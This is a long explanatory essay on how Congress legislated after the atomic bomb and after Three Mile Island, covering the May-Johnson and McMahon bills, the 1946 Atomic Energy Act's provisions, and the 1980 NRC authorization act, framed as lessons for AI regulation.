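# How Congress responded to the atomic bomb and to Three Mile Island, and what might carry over to AI

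## What were the two shocks, and what law was in place before each?

Two sudden nuclear events pushed the United States Congress to act. On 6 August 1945 an American bomber destroyed much of Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006) reprints the statement in which President Harry Truman revealed the weapon to the public that day. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a book-length history of the accident, has a chapter on each of the first five days.

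After Hiroshima, Congress created a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it a federal monopoly. After Three Mile Island, it kept the existing reactor regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and amended the law under which the agency worked. The two cases bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI event could put Congress under similar pressure. The responses were very different, partly because Congress had no peacetime law on atomic energy in 1945 but already had a long one in 1979.

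### The physics behind both

Atomic bombs and nuclear reactors both get their energy from fission. When a neutron, an uncharged particle from the core of an atom, strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is exactly 1, it holds steady. If k is above 1, the reaction grows, and after n rounds the number of fissions per round has multiplied by k to the power n.

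A bomb needs k well above 1 for a very short time. With k = 2 as a simple example, about 10^24 nuclei split in a single round by the eightieth doubling, which is roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Each round lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take about a millionth of a second. The heat then blows the material apart and the reaction stops.

Very few materials will do this. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which mostly does not split when a neutron hits it. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits readily. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by about one percent, so enriching uranium, which means separating them to raise the share of uranium-235, took enormous plants. The alternative was plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Engineers make it by leaving uranium-238 in a reactor until some of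 it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which they then extract from the intensely radioactive fuel. In 1945 the United States had one large complex for enriching uranium, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and one for making plutonium, at Hanford, Washington.

Congress later called enriched uranium and plutonium "fissionable material", and it called the uranium and thorium used to make them "source material". Fissionable material was scarce, but the basic theory was widely available. In October 1945 Truman told Congress that almost all scientists thought other countries already had it (Truman Library, 1945). A government that wanted to control the bomb therefore had physical things to control: a few plants, their output and the ore that went in.

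A power reactor uses the same reaction but holds k at 1. Its fuel can have a much lower concentration of uranium-235, because designers surround it with a "moderator", a substance that slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought even natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction with the right moderator. The experiments he and Leo Szilard were running at Columbia University helped bring the first federal money for the subject, $6,000 in February 1940. The reactors at Three Mile Island used ordinary water as the moderator and uranium enriched to about 3 percent. Operators adjust the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and the heat makes steam, which drives a turbine.

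Fuel that dilute cannot explode like a bomb, but it can overheat. The fragments of split atoms stay radioactive and keep giving off heat after the rods have stopped the chain reaction, at first about 6 percent of the reactor's full power. If the fuel loses its cooling water, it can melt and release radioactive material, which is why a reactor that had already shut down could still be wrecked in 1979.

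### August 1945: a secret Army project and no peacetime statute

The Army built the bomb through the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. Atomic Archive notes that they spent hundreds of millions of it on unproven processes, all in secret.

Congress approved the money mostly without knowing what it was for. In a War Department memo, Patterson (1945) explained that the funds came from the budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a general heading called "Expediting Production". Officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in secret session, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had testified off the record. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorized $800 million in 1944 through a clause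 whose purpose only eight legislators knew. That count depends on what qualifies as knowing, since Patterson also remarked that members had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents, unsurprisingly given how many people the sites employed.

Truman did ask questions as a senator, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, persuaded him to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) treats the project as the template for later secret programmes, with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. So most members learned of the bomb in August 1945, when the public did. They had no committee that specialised in the subject and hardly any staff who understood it.

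The project also had little law behind it. The Army had acted on the powers that Congress gave the government to wage war. No statute settled who would own the plants in peacetime, who could mine uranium or build a reactor, or what scientists could publish about their work. In his message of 3 October 1945, Truman called the war powers adequate for a war project and asked for a law to replace them now that the enemy had surrendered. He also urged Congress to act quickly, since many of the people who ran the plants were getting ready to leave, largely because nobody could tell them what national policy would be.

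Congress had no existing atomic energy law to build on, but it had the advantage that almost no private property was at stake. The federal government owned the plants and the stocks of material, and no company owned a power reactor because none existed. In section 1 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, the economy or politics.

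### March 1979: private owners, a regulator and a detailed statute

By 1979, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, passed as *Public Law 703* (1954), already governed nuclear power. It had separate chapters on source material, radioactive by-products, military uses and licences. Private utilities owned most of the country's power reactors and held federal licences for them under the act. A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, and the people at the controls needed their own licences.

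The NRC issued these licences, inspected the plants and could fine their owners. It had done so since 1975, after Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC as a separate body. Congress also reviewed the agency regularly, because the NRC needed a law to authorize its spending. *Public Law 95-601* (1978), enacted less than five months before the accident, authorized $333,007,000 for fiscal year 1979.

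After Three Mile Island, Congress could amend a section of the 1954 Act without having to create an agency or decide whether civilians or soldiers should run nuclear power. But it also had to deal with owners who had invested their own money in plants in reliance on federal licences, and with customers who used the electricity. In remarks of 7 December 1979, published as *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Carter (1979) spoke of serious shortcomings in both the government's work and the industry's, whereas in 1945 there had been no regulator to blame.

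### How a bill becomes law

A member of the Senate or the House of Representatives introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee holds hearings, may rewrite the text, and either lets the bill die or "reports" it to the full chamber. Members then debate, amend and vote on it. The other chamber goes through the same steps. If the two versions differ, a conference committee with members from both chambers agrees on one text, and each chamber votes on that. The President then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

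Most bills do not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Calendars of the United States House of Representatives and History of Legislation* (1948) lists 9,748 bills for the 1945–46 Congress, of which about one in six became law.

The Congressional Record (1945) shows that Senator Brien McMahon introduced S. 1717, the bill that became the 1946 Act, on 20 December 1945. It was a rival to the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department favoured. S. 1717 went to the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which McMahon chaired. According to the House's calendar, the committee reported the bill on 19 April 1946 and the Senate passed it on 1 June. The House passed its own version on 20 July. The bill went to conference on 22 July, where the conferees struck out most of the substantive amendments, as Atomic Archive records. Both chambers accepted the result on 26 July. Any bill still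 pending when the session ended on 2 August died, so if the conference had lasted another week or so, McMahon would have had to start again in 1947.

The first statute to change the NRC's powers after Three Mile Island was the agency's authorization act for fiscal 1980, S. 562, which became *Public Law 96-295* (1980). Authorization acts permit an agency's spending for a period (separate appropriation acts supply the money), and Congress often uses them to change the agency's powers too. The NRC's chief lawyer, Shapar (1980), told his colleagues in *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act* that the act made the first change to the substantive law on the agency since the accident.

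Meanwhile, President Carter had set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island through *Executive Order 12130* (Carter, 1979). It soon became known as the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission had six months from its first meeting to report, and it delivered its report on 30 October (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

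| Event | Date | Days since the shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiroshima** | 6 August 1945 | 0 |
| Truman urges Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill | 3 October 1945 | 58 |
| McMahon introduces his bill | 20 December 1945 | 136 |
| Senate passes the McMahon bill | 1 June 1946 | 299 |
| House passes it, with amendments | 20 July 1946 | 348 |
| Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | 1 August 1946 | 360 |
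| **Three Mile Island accident** | 28 March 1979 | 0 |
| Carter creates the Kemeny Commission | 11 April 1979 | 14 |
| Senate passes the NRC authorization bill | 17 July 1979 | 111 |
| Kemeny Commission reports | 30 October 1979 | 216 |
| House passes its version of the bill | 4 December 1979 | 251 |
| Carter signs the NRC authorization act | 30 June 1980 | 460 |

Congress took 100 days longer to amend an existing law after Three Mile Island than it had taken to create a new agency after the atomic bomb. The Senate passed its first version more than three months before the Kemeny Commission reported. The delay came after the House voted in December 1979, when the two chambers needed more than six months to settle on a single text. Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 951* (1980) records that the House accepted the conference text on 10 June 1980 by 386 votes to 9.

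### Statutes and rules

The 460 days measure only action by Congress, but agencies write much of American regulation. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. A rule, or regulation, is a text that an agency writes under a power given to it by a statute. Usually the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final version. Companies have to obey a rule as they would a statute, but the agency can later revise it through the same procedure without going back to Congress, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers.

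The 1980 act has examples of both. Congress itself raised the maximum fine the NRC could impose for a single violation from $5,000 to $100,000, which required no new rule. It also ordered the NRC to write regulations limiting how many people could live around a new reactor site, but let the agency choose the numbers. The NRC had to refuse a construction permit to any plant that failed to meet those regulations, unless the utility had applied by 1 October 1979.

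A law does not always change anything at a plant on the day it is signed. Congress required every reactor licence to include a duty to notify the NRC immediately of an accident that could release too much radioactive material. But Shapar reported that the members who negotiated the final text meant this duty to start only once the NRC had issued guidelines on which accidents counted.

In August 1945, no civilian agency had the power to write rules on atomic energy, and none would until Congress created one. In March 1979, the NRC could act at once under its existing powers. By the time Congress finished its act, the agency had so many studies under way that the negotiators told it to reuse them where it could for the reports the act required.

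## Why did Congress reject the Army's bill and create a civilian commission?

Government scientists began planning a peacetime law on atomic energy a year before Hiroshima. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, and his colleagues James Conant and Irvin Stewart wrote a proposal for controlling atomic energy within the United States. Conant sent it to Stimson that September. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised Truman on the bomb and on postwar policy, asked for a bill. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote one based on the scientists' proposal. The committee reviewed the draft on 19 July, three days after the first atomic test in New Mexico.

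So the bill that Truman recommended to Congress came from the department that already ran the programme. Royall and Marbury based their proposed agency on the structure of the Manhattan Project. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, the day of Truman's message. May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Johnson was a senior member of its Senate counterpart.

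### What the May-Johnson bill would have done

The bill put atomic energy under a commission of part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator to run the agency day to day. Royall and Marbury's original draft had nine commissioners, five civilians and four officers. The commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the President would have limited power to remove them. The two lawyers wanted experts to control the field with as little political interference as possible. They also planned four advisory boards, on military uses, industry, research and medicine, open only to people with technical qualifications.

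Critics worried most about the administrator, who would be at work every day while the commissioners were not. The bill allowed members of the armed forces to serve as administrator and as deputy. It also required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which made people suspect that the Army would supply one and the Navy the other. Allowing officers to serve would have changed the law, because an 1870 statute barred active-duty Army officers from civil office. An officer who accepted such an office lost his commission.

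The secrecy provisions frightened many scientists. Sources differ on the maximum penalty for breaking the commission's security rules. Atomic Archive gives ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives five years and the same fine. Even under the lower penalty, a scientist who talked too freely about his own work could have lost his career and everything he owned. The fine was more than six times the $15,000 annual salary Congress later set for the AEC's general manager.

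Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had another objection, which would have applied equally to an entirely civilian agency. They argued in a petition that the commission and its administrator would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because their own security rules could hide the decisions people might want to criticise. They also complained that the bill told the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science but included no way to enforce this.

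Groves, Bush and Conant defended the bill before the House, arguing that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Several of the project's most famous physicists, including Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable, although Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Supporters could also cite Truman's message, which had argued for acting quickly.

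### One day of hearings and the scientists' campaign

May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, and the committee heard mainly from people close to the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum, Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, scientists who had worked on the project, called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The *Chicago Sun* accused the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress. Szilard and others went to Washington and met a group of representatives, and May agreed to a second day.

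On 18 October Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told the committee that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), is only 141 pages long. The committee later approved the bill, but the full House never voted on it.

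According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), the Chicago scientists also enlisted the legal help of Edward Levi, a law professor at their university. Levi argued that the government could not support a bill that "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". This was a narrower claim than saying that soldiers should not run science, but it would also apply to a civilian commission that could decide who might work with which materials and what they might publish, because those are decisions about how people do research.

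The scientists are hard to sort into two camps. Fermi accepted the bill, but the same museum quotes him as warning that scientists could not work for the government, even if they were willing, and that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free of control. The museum reports that the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill. Those who accepted it tended to be senior scientists who had worked closely with Groves, and they had more influence in Washington in early October than a month later.

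In November the local groups formed the national Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had only a small office in Washington and one secretary, but its members could explain the bomb at a time when few legislators could. Time magazine reported that critics of the bill, who saw the atom as a frontier of knowledge, thought the bill reflected an Army view of it as primarily a weapon. Urey wanted a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, which went much further than anything Congress was considering.

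### How the bill stalled in the Senate

The bill ran into a Senate dispute that had begun before Johnson introduced it. On 7 September, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, had proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to study the bomb and atomic energy, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945). The same article mentions a first bill by McMahon, which would have put atomic energy under federal control and banned private exploitation. When the May-Johnson bill arrived in October, Vandenberg held it up.

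Jurisdiction mattered because the committee that receives a bill chooses the witnesses and controls the pace. In the House, the bill's sponsor chaired the committee that received it, and he had planned to finish the hearings in a day. The Senate's Military Affairs Committee might have moved almost as quickly. Vandenberg needed the House's agreement to set up his joint committee, and the attempt failed.

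McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first year in the Senate, then persuaded the chamber to create its own special committee on atomic energy, and he became its chairman on 22 October. But the committee was not friendly to him. When the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) met on 28 November, the ten senators present included Johnson, whose name was on the rival bill, and Vandenberg.

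Truman withdrew his support for the bill late in 1945, after John Snyder gave him a critical analysis of it. Snyder directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, the White House office in charge of returning the economy to peacetime. He objected, among other things, that the bill neglected research into peaceful uses of atomic energy.

The National WWII Museum gives much of the credit to the hearings and the public outcry, and says Truman's decision to withdraw his support for the bill prompted the Senate committee's work. Atomic Archive says support was already eroding when he withdrew his. That seems more plausible to me than Truman being the first to back away, because the Senate had created McMahon's committee by 22 October, only four days after Szilard testified.

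### From the McMahon bill to the Act

The special committee began with physics lessons. Its scientific adviser was Condon, by then director of the National Bureau of Standards, and its special assistant was James Newman, a lawyer and mathematician. The committee held hearings from 27 November until 20 December. One witness predicted that atomic energy might bring an industrial revolution in about twelve years, and argued that narrow security rules had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. The second claim was awkward for the War Department, which based its case for secrecy on the project's success.

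Newman drafted the new bill with Byron Miller, a lawyer from Snyder's office. So the War Department's bill faced competition from inside the administration as well as from the laboratories, and a chairman was ready to introduce the alternative. The archived *Byron S. Miller papers* include drafts of the legislation and Miller's notes and memoranda.

McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December. It provided for five full-time commissioners and made no exception to the rule against serving officers in civil posts. It also allowed much more openness about science. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, quotes the bill's original statement of purpose, which promised free dissemination of basic scientific information and "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information.

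Groves opposed the bill at the committee's hearings in January. He thought its security provisions were weak and that it gave the military too small a role, and he objected to civilian custody of atomic weapons. He also argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners, who would be reluctant to give up their other work. His point about recruitment was reasonable, but part-time commissioners would also have depended heavily on the administrator.

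Truman sided with McMahon in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), released on 2 February. He asked for a commission made up exclusively of civilians, though former officers could serve. He wanted full-time members and preferred three to a larger group, which he thought unwieldy. He wrote that the government should have a monopoly on fissionable material, but that controls on information must not "stifle scientific progress". Four months earlier he had urged Congress to pass a bill with part-time commissioners and an administrator who could be a general.

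Two weeks after the letter, on 16 February, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected and that Canadian authorities had made arrests in a spy case. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

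The spy case changed the bill's provisions on secrecy more than those on civilian control. It made the openness of the December bill very hard to defend. Senators who wanted a tougher law changed the title of the section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and removed its promise of maximum liberality. The case did not show that civilians were worse than soldiers at keeping secrets, since Nunn May had obtained his information while the Army was in charge.

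Vandenberg then proposed giving the armed forces a formal role alongside the commission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Groves persuaded him to propose this. The first version, which the committee adopted in March over McMahon's opposition, let a military board review anything the board considered relevant to "the common defense and security". Since almost any decision about atomic energy could affect national security, the board could have involved itself in nearly all of the commission's work.

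The scientists also campaigned against the amendment, and by this time many other groups supported civilian control, including the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Farm Bureau. Campaigners formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy, and thousands of people wrote to the committee in protest. Vandenberg agreed to narrower wording that confined the board to "military applications".

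Under the compromise in the final Act, the Secretaries of War and the Navy choose the members of the Military Liaison Committee. The commission must keep the committee fully informed and consult it on all matters that the committee considers military applications, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If the committee objects to something the commission has done or failed to do, it can take the objection to the two Secretaries. If either Secretary agrees, he can take it to the President, whose decision is final.

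The liaison committee had no veto, but it could bring a dispute to the President with a cabinet member's support. This gave the commission a strong reason to settle disagreements early.

The special committee reported the bill on 19 April. Its 125-page report included an article by Condon on the development of atomic energy and a reading list on the science and politics, and the government sold copies for 20 cents. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" together, so there is no list of who supported it.

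The bill had a harder time in the House, where it went to May's Military Affairs Committee. That gave supporters of the earlier bill another chance to shape the law. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, had to answer the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that open research could prolong the country's lead in science.

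The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, but with amendments that, among other changes, required a military member on the commission and rewrote the patent section. Patents caused more trouble than later accounts suggest. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, called the patent fight the clearest and most bitter example of a wider conflict between security and private property.

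In the House-Senate conference, Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for 90 minutes in favour of the Senate's patent section. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* quotes Miller's approving account of the speech, but suggests that Millikin may have been protecting his own investments. The conferees kept the Senate's approach to patents and dropped most of the substantive House amendments, including the requirement for a military commissioner.

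| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commissioners** | Part-time; nine in the original draft | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| **Military role** | Officers could serve as administrator and deputy | No exception for serving officers | An officer heads the Division of Military Application; a liaison committee can appeal to the President through either Secretary |
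| **Custody of weapons** | Commission controls materials and plants, possibly under an officer as administrator | Civilian commission | Civilian commission, unless the President orders delivery to the armed forces |
| **Research freedom** | General instructions to advance science, with no means of enforcement | Free release of basic scientific information | Commission must support outside research, within the secrecy rules |
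| **Secrecy** | Commission sets security rules, with heavy fines and prison terms | "Maximum liberality" for related technical information | Restricted data stay secret unless the government releases them |

### Was it really civilians against the military?

McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, and people continued to describe it that way. This was not quite fair to the May-Johnson bill, which also would have transferred atomic energy from the Army to a new commission. The bill allowed military officers to hold both top posts, but Truman could have appointed civilians instead.

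The final Act also gave the military a larger role than the slogan of civilian control suggested. Congress required the director of the Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces, and it exempted that post from the 1870 rule so that an officer could hold it without losing his commission. On this point the Act went further than the May-Johnson bill, which let whoever made the appointment decide whether to choose an officer. The Act also included the military liaison committee, which had no counterpart in McMahon's original bill.

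Still, the two designs differed in ways that would have affected everyday decisions. The May-Johnson bill would have allowed an officer to run the whole agency under part-time commissioners, while the Act put an officer in charge of only one of four divisions. The Act's commissioners worked full-time, and the general manager had only the executive functions they chose to give him. Groves must have thought the difference was real, because he fought hard against McMahon's bill.

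Custody of the bombs is a more doubtful case. The Act left weapons with the commission but allowed the President to order their delivery to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that under Truman the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces obtained nearly all of it. Congress had not substantially changed the clause in the meantime, so McMahon's victory on civilian custody lasted only as long as Presidents agreed with him.

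### How much did the slogan matter?

Most accounts give the scientists and their argument for civilian control a good deal of the credit. The National WWII Museum concludes that they succeeded in their broader mission, and quotes a legal scholar who in 1948 called them "a major political factor" in the legislation. The scholar is very probably Miller, whose article *A Law Is Passed* (1948) appeared in a law review. Miller knew the negotiations firsthand, but he had also helped write the bill whose success he was describing.

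The standard narrative comes from *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), which has a similar problem. Richard Hewlett was the AEC's chief historian and could use classified files, but by his own account the agency's officials could ask for changes to his work. An official history of the AEC was also unlikely to argue that Congress should have created something else. This does not make either account wrong, and the votes and texts are on record, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims of who persuaded whom.

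*The President and the Bomb* agrees that the Act embodied civilian control, but adds that late changes thwarted some of the scientists' goals, including by imposing heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. On this reading, the slogan helped the scientists win civilian control of the programme but did little to help them on secrecy, one of their first complaints about the May-Johnson bill.

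The slogan of civilian control probably mattered most in the spring of 1946, when protests forced Vandenberg to narrow his amendment. Civilian control was a familiar American principle that people could understand without knowing any physics. It would have been hard to get women's clubs and farmers to write to Washington about the release of technical data or the working hours of commissioners.

It explains much less about the autumn of 1945, when the May-Johnson bill stalled. Vandenberg did as much as anyone to stop that bill, but a few months later he proposed a larger role for the military. He wanted a new committee to study the subject before Congress legislated. If the Senate had sent the bill straight to its Military Affairs Committee in October, the scientists would have had perhaps a few weeks to organise, without a federation or a sympathetic committee chairman.

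## What did the 1946 Act reserve to the federal government?

The public argument was mostly about civilian control, but the law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 also made the new AEC the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium under American jurisdiction. Apart from small research facilities, the AEC also owned every plant that could make these materials. Private companies could still mine uranium and do research, and at least on paper they could use atomic energy if the AEC gave them a licence.

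Truman admitted in his February letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946) that a government monopoly had disadvantages. He thought them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce materials that affected the safety of the whole country.

### Plants and contractors

Section 4 of the Act made it illegal for anyone but the federal government to own a plant for producing fissionable material, or to produce the material without authority. Producing meant making it, refining it or separating it from other substances, so mining uranium ore did not count. A plant included any equipment capable of production and any important part specially designed for that equipment. A company needed a licence to make or sell such a part.

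The Act made an exception for research. A university or company could own a facility that produced a little fissionable material if the AEC thought the facility was too slow to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

Congress let the AEC hire contractors to produce fissionable material in government facilities, or keep the Army's existing contracts in force, rather than run the plants itself. A contractor could not subcontract the work without permission, and had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules. At least once a year, the President decided how much fissionable material the country would produce.

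### Owning plutonium, licensing uranium

Under Section 5, only the AEC could own fissionable material. A laboratory could hold some with the AEC's permission, but could not sell it or refuse to return it. Source material could remain private property, and its owner kept the proceeds of a sale. Once the material had been mined, though, the owner needed a licence to transfer more than a trivial amount, and the buyer needed one to receive it.

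| | Fissionable material | Source material | By-product material |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it was** | Plutonium, enriched uranium and anything similar that the AEC added | Uranium, thorium and ores containing enough of either | Other radioactive material from making or using fissionable material |
| **Private ownership** | None | Yes, with exceptions on public land | Not ruled out |
| **Main control** | No possession or transfer without the AEC's authority | Licence to transfer, receive or export it after mining | AEC chose who received its supplies |
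| **Ordinary maximum penalty** | $10,000 and five years in prison | $5,000 and two years | $5,000 and two years |

The AEC could also declare other materials fissionable if it found that they could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned such a material would then lose title to it and receive compensation.

Congress directed the AEC to distribute enough of its fissionable material for "widespread independent research", with or without charge, but never enough for an applicant to build a weapon. The AEC had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for a purpose they had not disclosed. It could not supply any to foreign governments.

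The looser rules for source material made sense because nobody could turn ore into a bomb without a plant that only the government could own. Congress also wanted people to look for uranium, so it let the AEC guarantee prices in advance and barred the agency from demanding reports that would discourage independent prospectors. But if the AEC needed more ore, it could requisition ore or the land containing it, as long as it paid.

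Congress reserved uranium and thorium on public land for the government, subject to existing claims. It also barred anyone who had learned of a deposit through secret work on the bomb from profiting by staking a claim there.

### Weapons and civilian uses

Under section 6, the AEC could produce atomic bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Nobody else could make or acquire one without authorization. The President and the Bomb points out that the section covers making and keeping weapons but not using them, although people often cite the Act as the only formal statutory basis for the President's power to launch nuclear weapons.

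Section 7 covered civilian uses. A company needed a licence to use atomic energy or to make equipment that used it, although Congress exempted research and medical treatment. Before issuing any licence, the AEC had to write a report on the proposed kind of use, estimating its social, political, economic and international effects and recommending any new laws. The President then sent the report to Congress, which had 90 days in session to act before the AEC could license anyone.

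The waiting period let Congress intervene before each use was licensed, but licensing could begin if Congress did nothing. Licences had to be temporary, revocable and non-exclusive, and the AEC had to refuse or restrict a licence that might help one company monopolise the field.

However, section 7 also barred the AEC from licensing an activity that produced fissionable material as a side effect. An ordinary uranium reactor makes some plutonium as it runs, so it counted as a production plant even if its owner only wanted the heat. A private utility therefore could not have owned a power reactor, no matter how long Congress had considered the report, unless the reactor's fuel contained practically no uranium-238.

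Utilities could buy energy from the government instead. Representative Carl Durham of North Carolina told the House in July 1946 that producing a pound of plutonium at Hanford released about 10 million kilowatt-hours of heat (Congressional Record, 1946). The Columbia River carried that heat away. Congress let the AEC use such energy itself, give it to other agencies, or sell it to public and private utilities if the contracts kept resale prices reasonable.

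### Which inventions could people patent?

Patents were a problem because they were published and had to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to copy it. A patent on a good way to enrich uranium would have given everyone the instructions. Newman and Miller thought permanently secret patents were absurd, and asked readers to imagine the confusion if one ended up in court.

The wartime project had filed patent applications, including some for the bomb itself. Captain Robert Lavender, its patent adviser, assured the Senate committee that the Patent Office kept the applications "in separate safes". He had wanted the government to file first because he expected outsiders to rush to file once the bomb went off, but McMahon still wondered why anyone needed to patent an atomic bomb.

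In section 11, Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. The inventor had to send the AEC a full description within 60 days of completing the invention or realising it had such a use, unless a patent application filed by then described it.

Many inventions also had other uses. Congress left those patents in force but cancelled the owner's rights over any use in producing fissionable material or in an atomic weapon. Newman and Miller noted that this would apply even to a patented hammer or stepladder at Oak Ridge. They gave high-vacuum pumps as a more realistic case. The patent owner could still control sales to ordinary factories, but the AEC could license a rival to make the same pumps for its own plants.

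The Act also exempted researchers from patents when they did atomic research. A physicist could build and use a copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles, without paying the patent owner, but a company could not make copies to sell to physicists.

Inventors could still patent devices for the peaceful use of atomic energy. If the AEC found such a device important enough, it had to declare the patent "affected with the public interest". The AEC and any company with a section 7 licence could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and the owner could not get a court to stop them. The drafters wanted this compulsory licensing because the owner of a patent on one essential part could otherwise have blocked a whole industry. The AEC could also take over almost any atomic patent completely, with compensation.

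An inventor's payment depended on what Congress had taken away. If Congress revoked a patent, wholly or partly, the owner was entitled to "just compensation". The owner of a compulsorily licensed patent received royalties, which the AEC set if the two sides could not agree. Someone who invented a new production method and could not patent it had to apply for an award. Congress provided only that the AEC "may grant" one, so Newman and Miller overstated the case when they described this inventor as "assured of a reward".

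A board of at least two AEC employees considered the claims. It had to weigh how new, useful and important the invention was, how much the government had paid towards it and, except when setting royalties, how much it had been used. It could also consider the cost of development. Newman and Miller joked that setting royalties for untried devices in an unknown field would tax "a corps of clairvoyants". An inventor could appeal within 30 days to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the court had to accept the AEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

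### Compensation and penalties

Section 13 set out how to compensate owners for property the government took, including ore, land and patents. The AEC decided the amount. An owner who rejected it received half immediately and could sue for the rest. If the AEC valued a mine at $100,000 and the owner thought it was worth $160,000, the owner would get $50,000 and could sue for another $110,000. This procedure let the government take what it needed without waiting for an agreement, but it left the owner short of money during the lawsuit.

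The penalties in section 16 were harsher for the activities that Congress had reserved to the government. Anyone who deliberately owned a production plant, held plutonium or made an atomic weapon without authority faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Selling uranium ore without a licence carried up to two years and a $5,000 fine. Intent to help a foreign country raised the maximum prison term to 20 years for both kinds of offence. For the reserved activities, a court could impose death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. The Act set separate penalties to protect restricted data.

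### A miner, a chemical firm, an inventor and a hospital

Suppose a miner finds uranium on her own land in Colorado in 1947. She owns the ore and does not have to report it while it is in the ground. Once she digs it up, she can sell it to the AEC or a licensed buyer, but she needs her own licence to deliver it. If she had found it on public land under a new claim, the AEC could have demanded the ore and paid her for finding and extracting it, including a profit, but not for its value in the ground. She can patent a better rock drill, since mining does not count as producing fissionable material.

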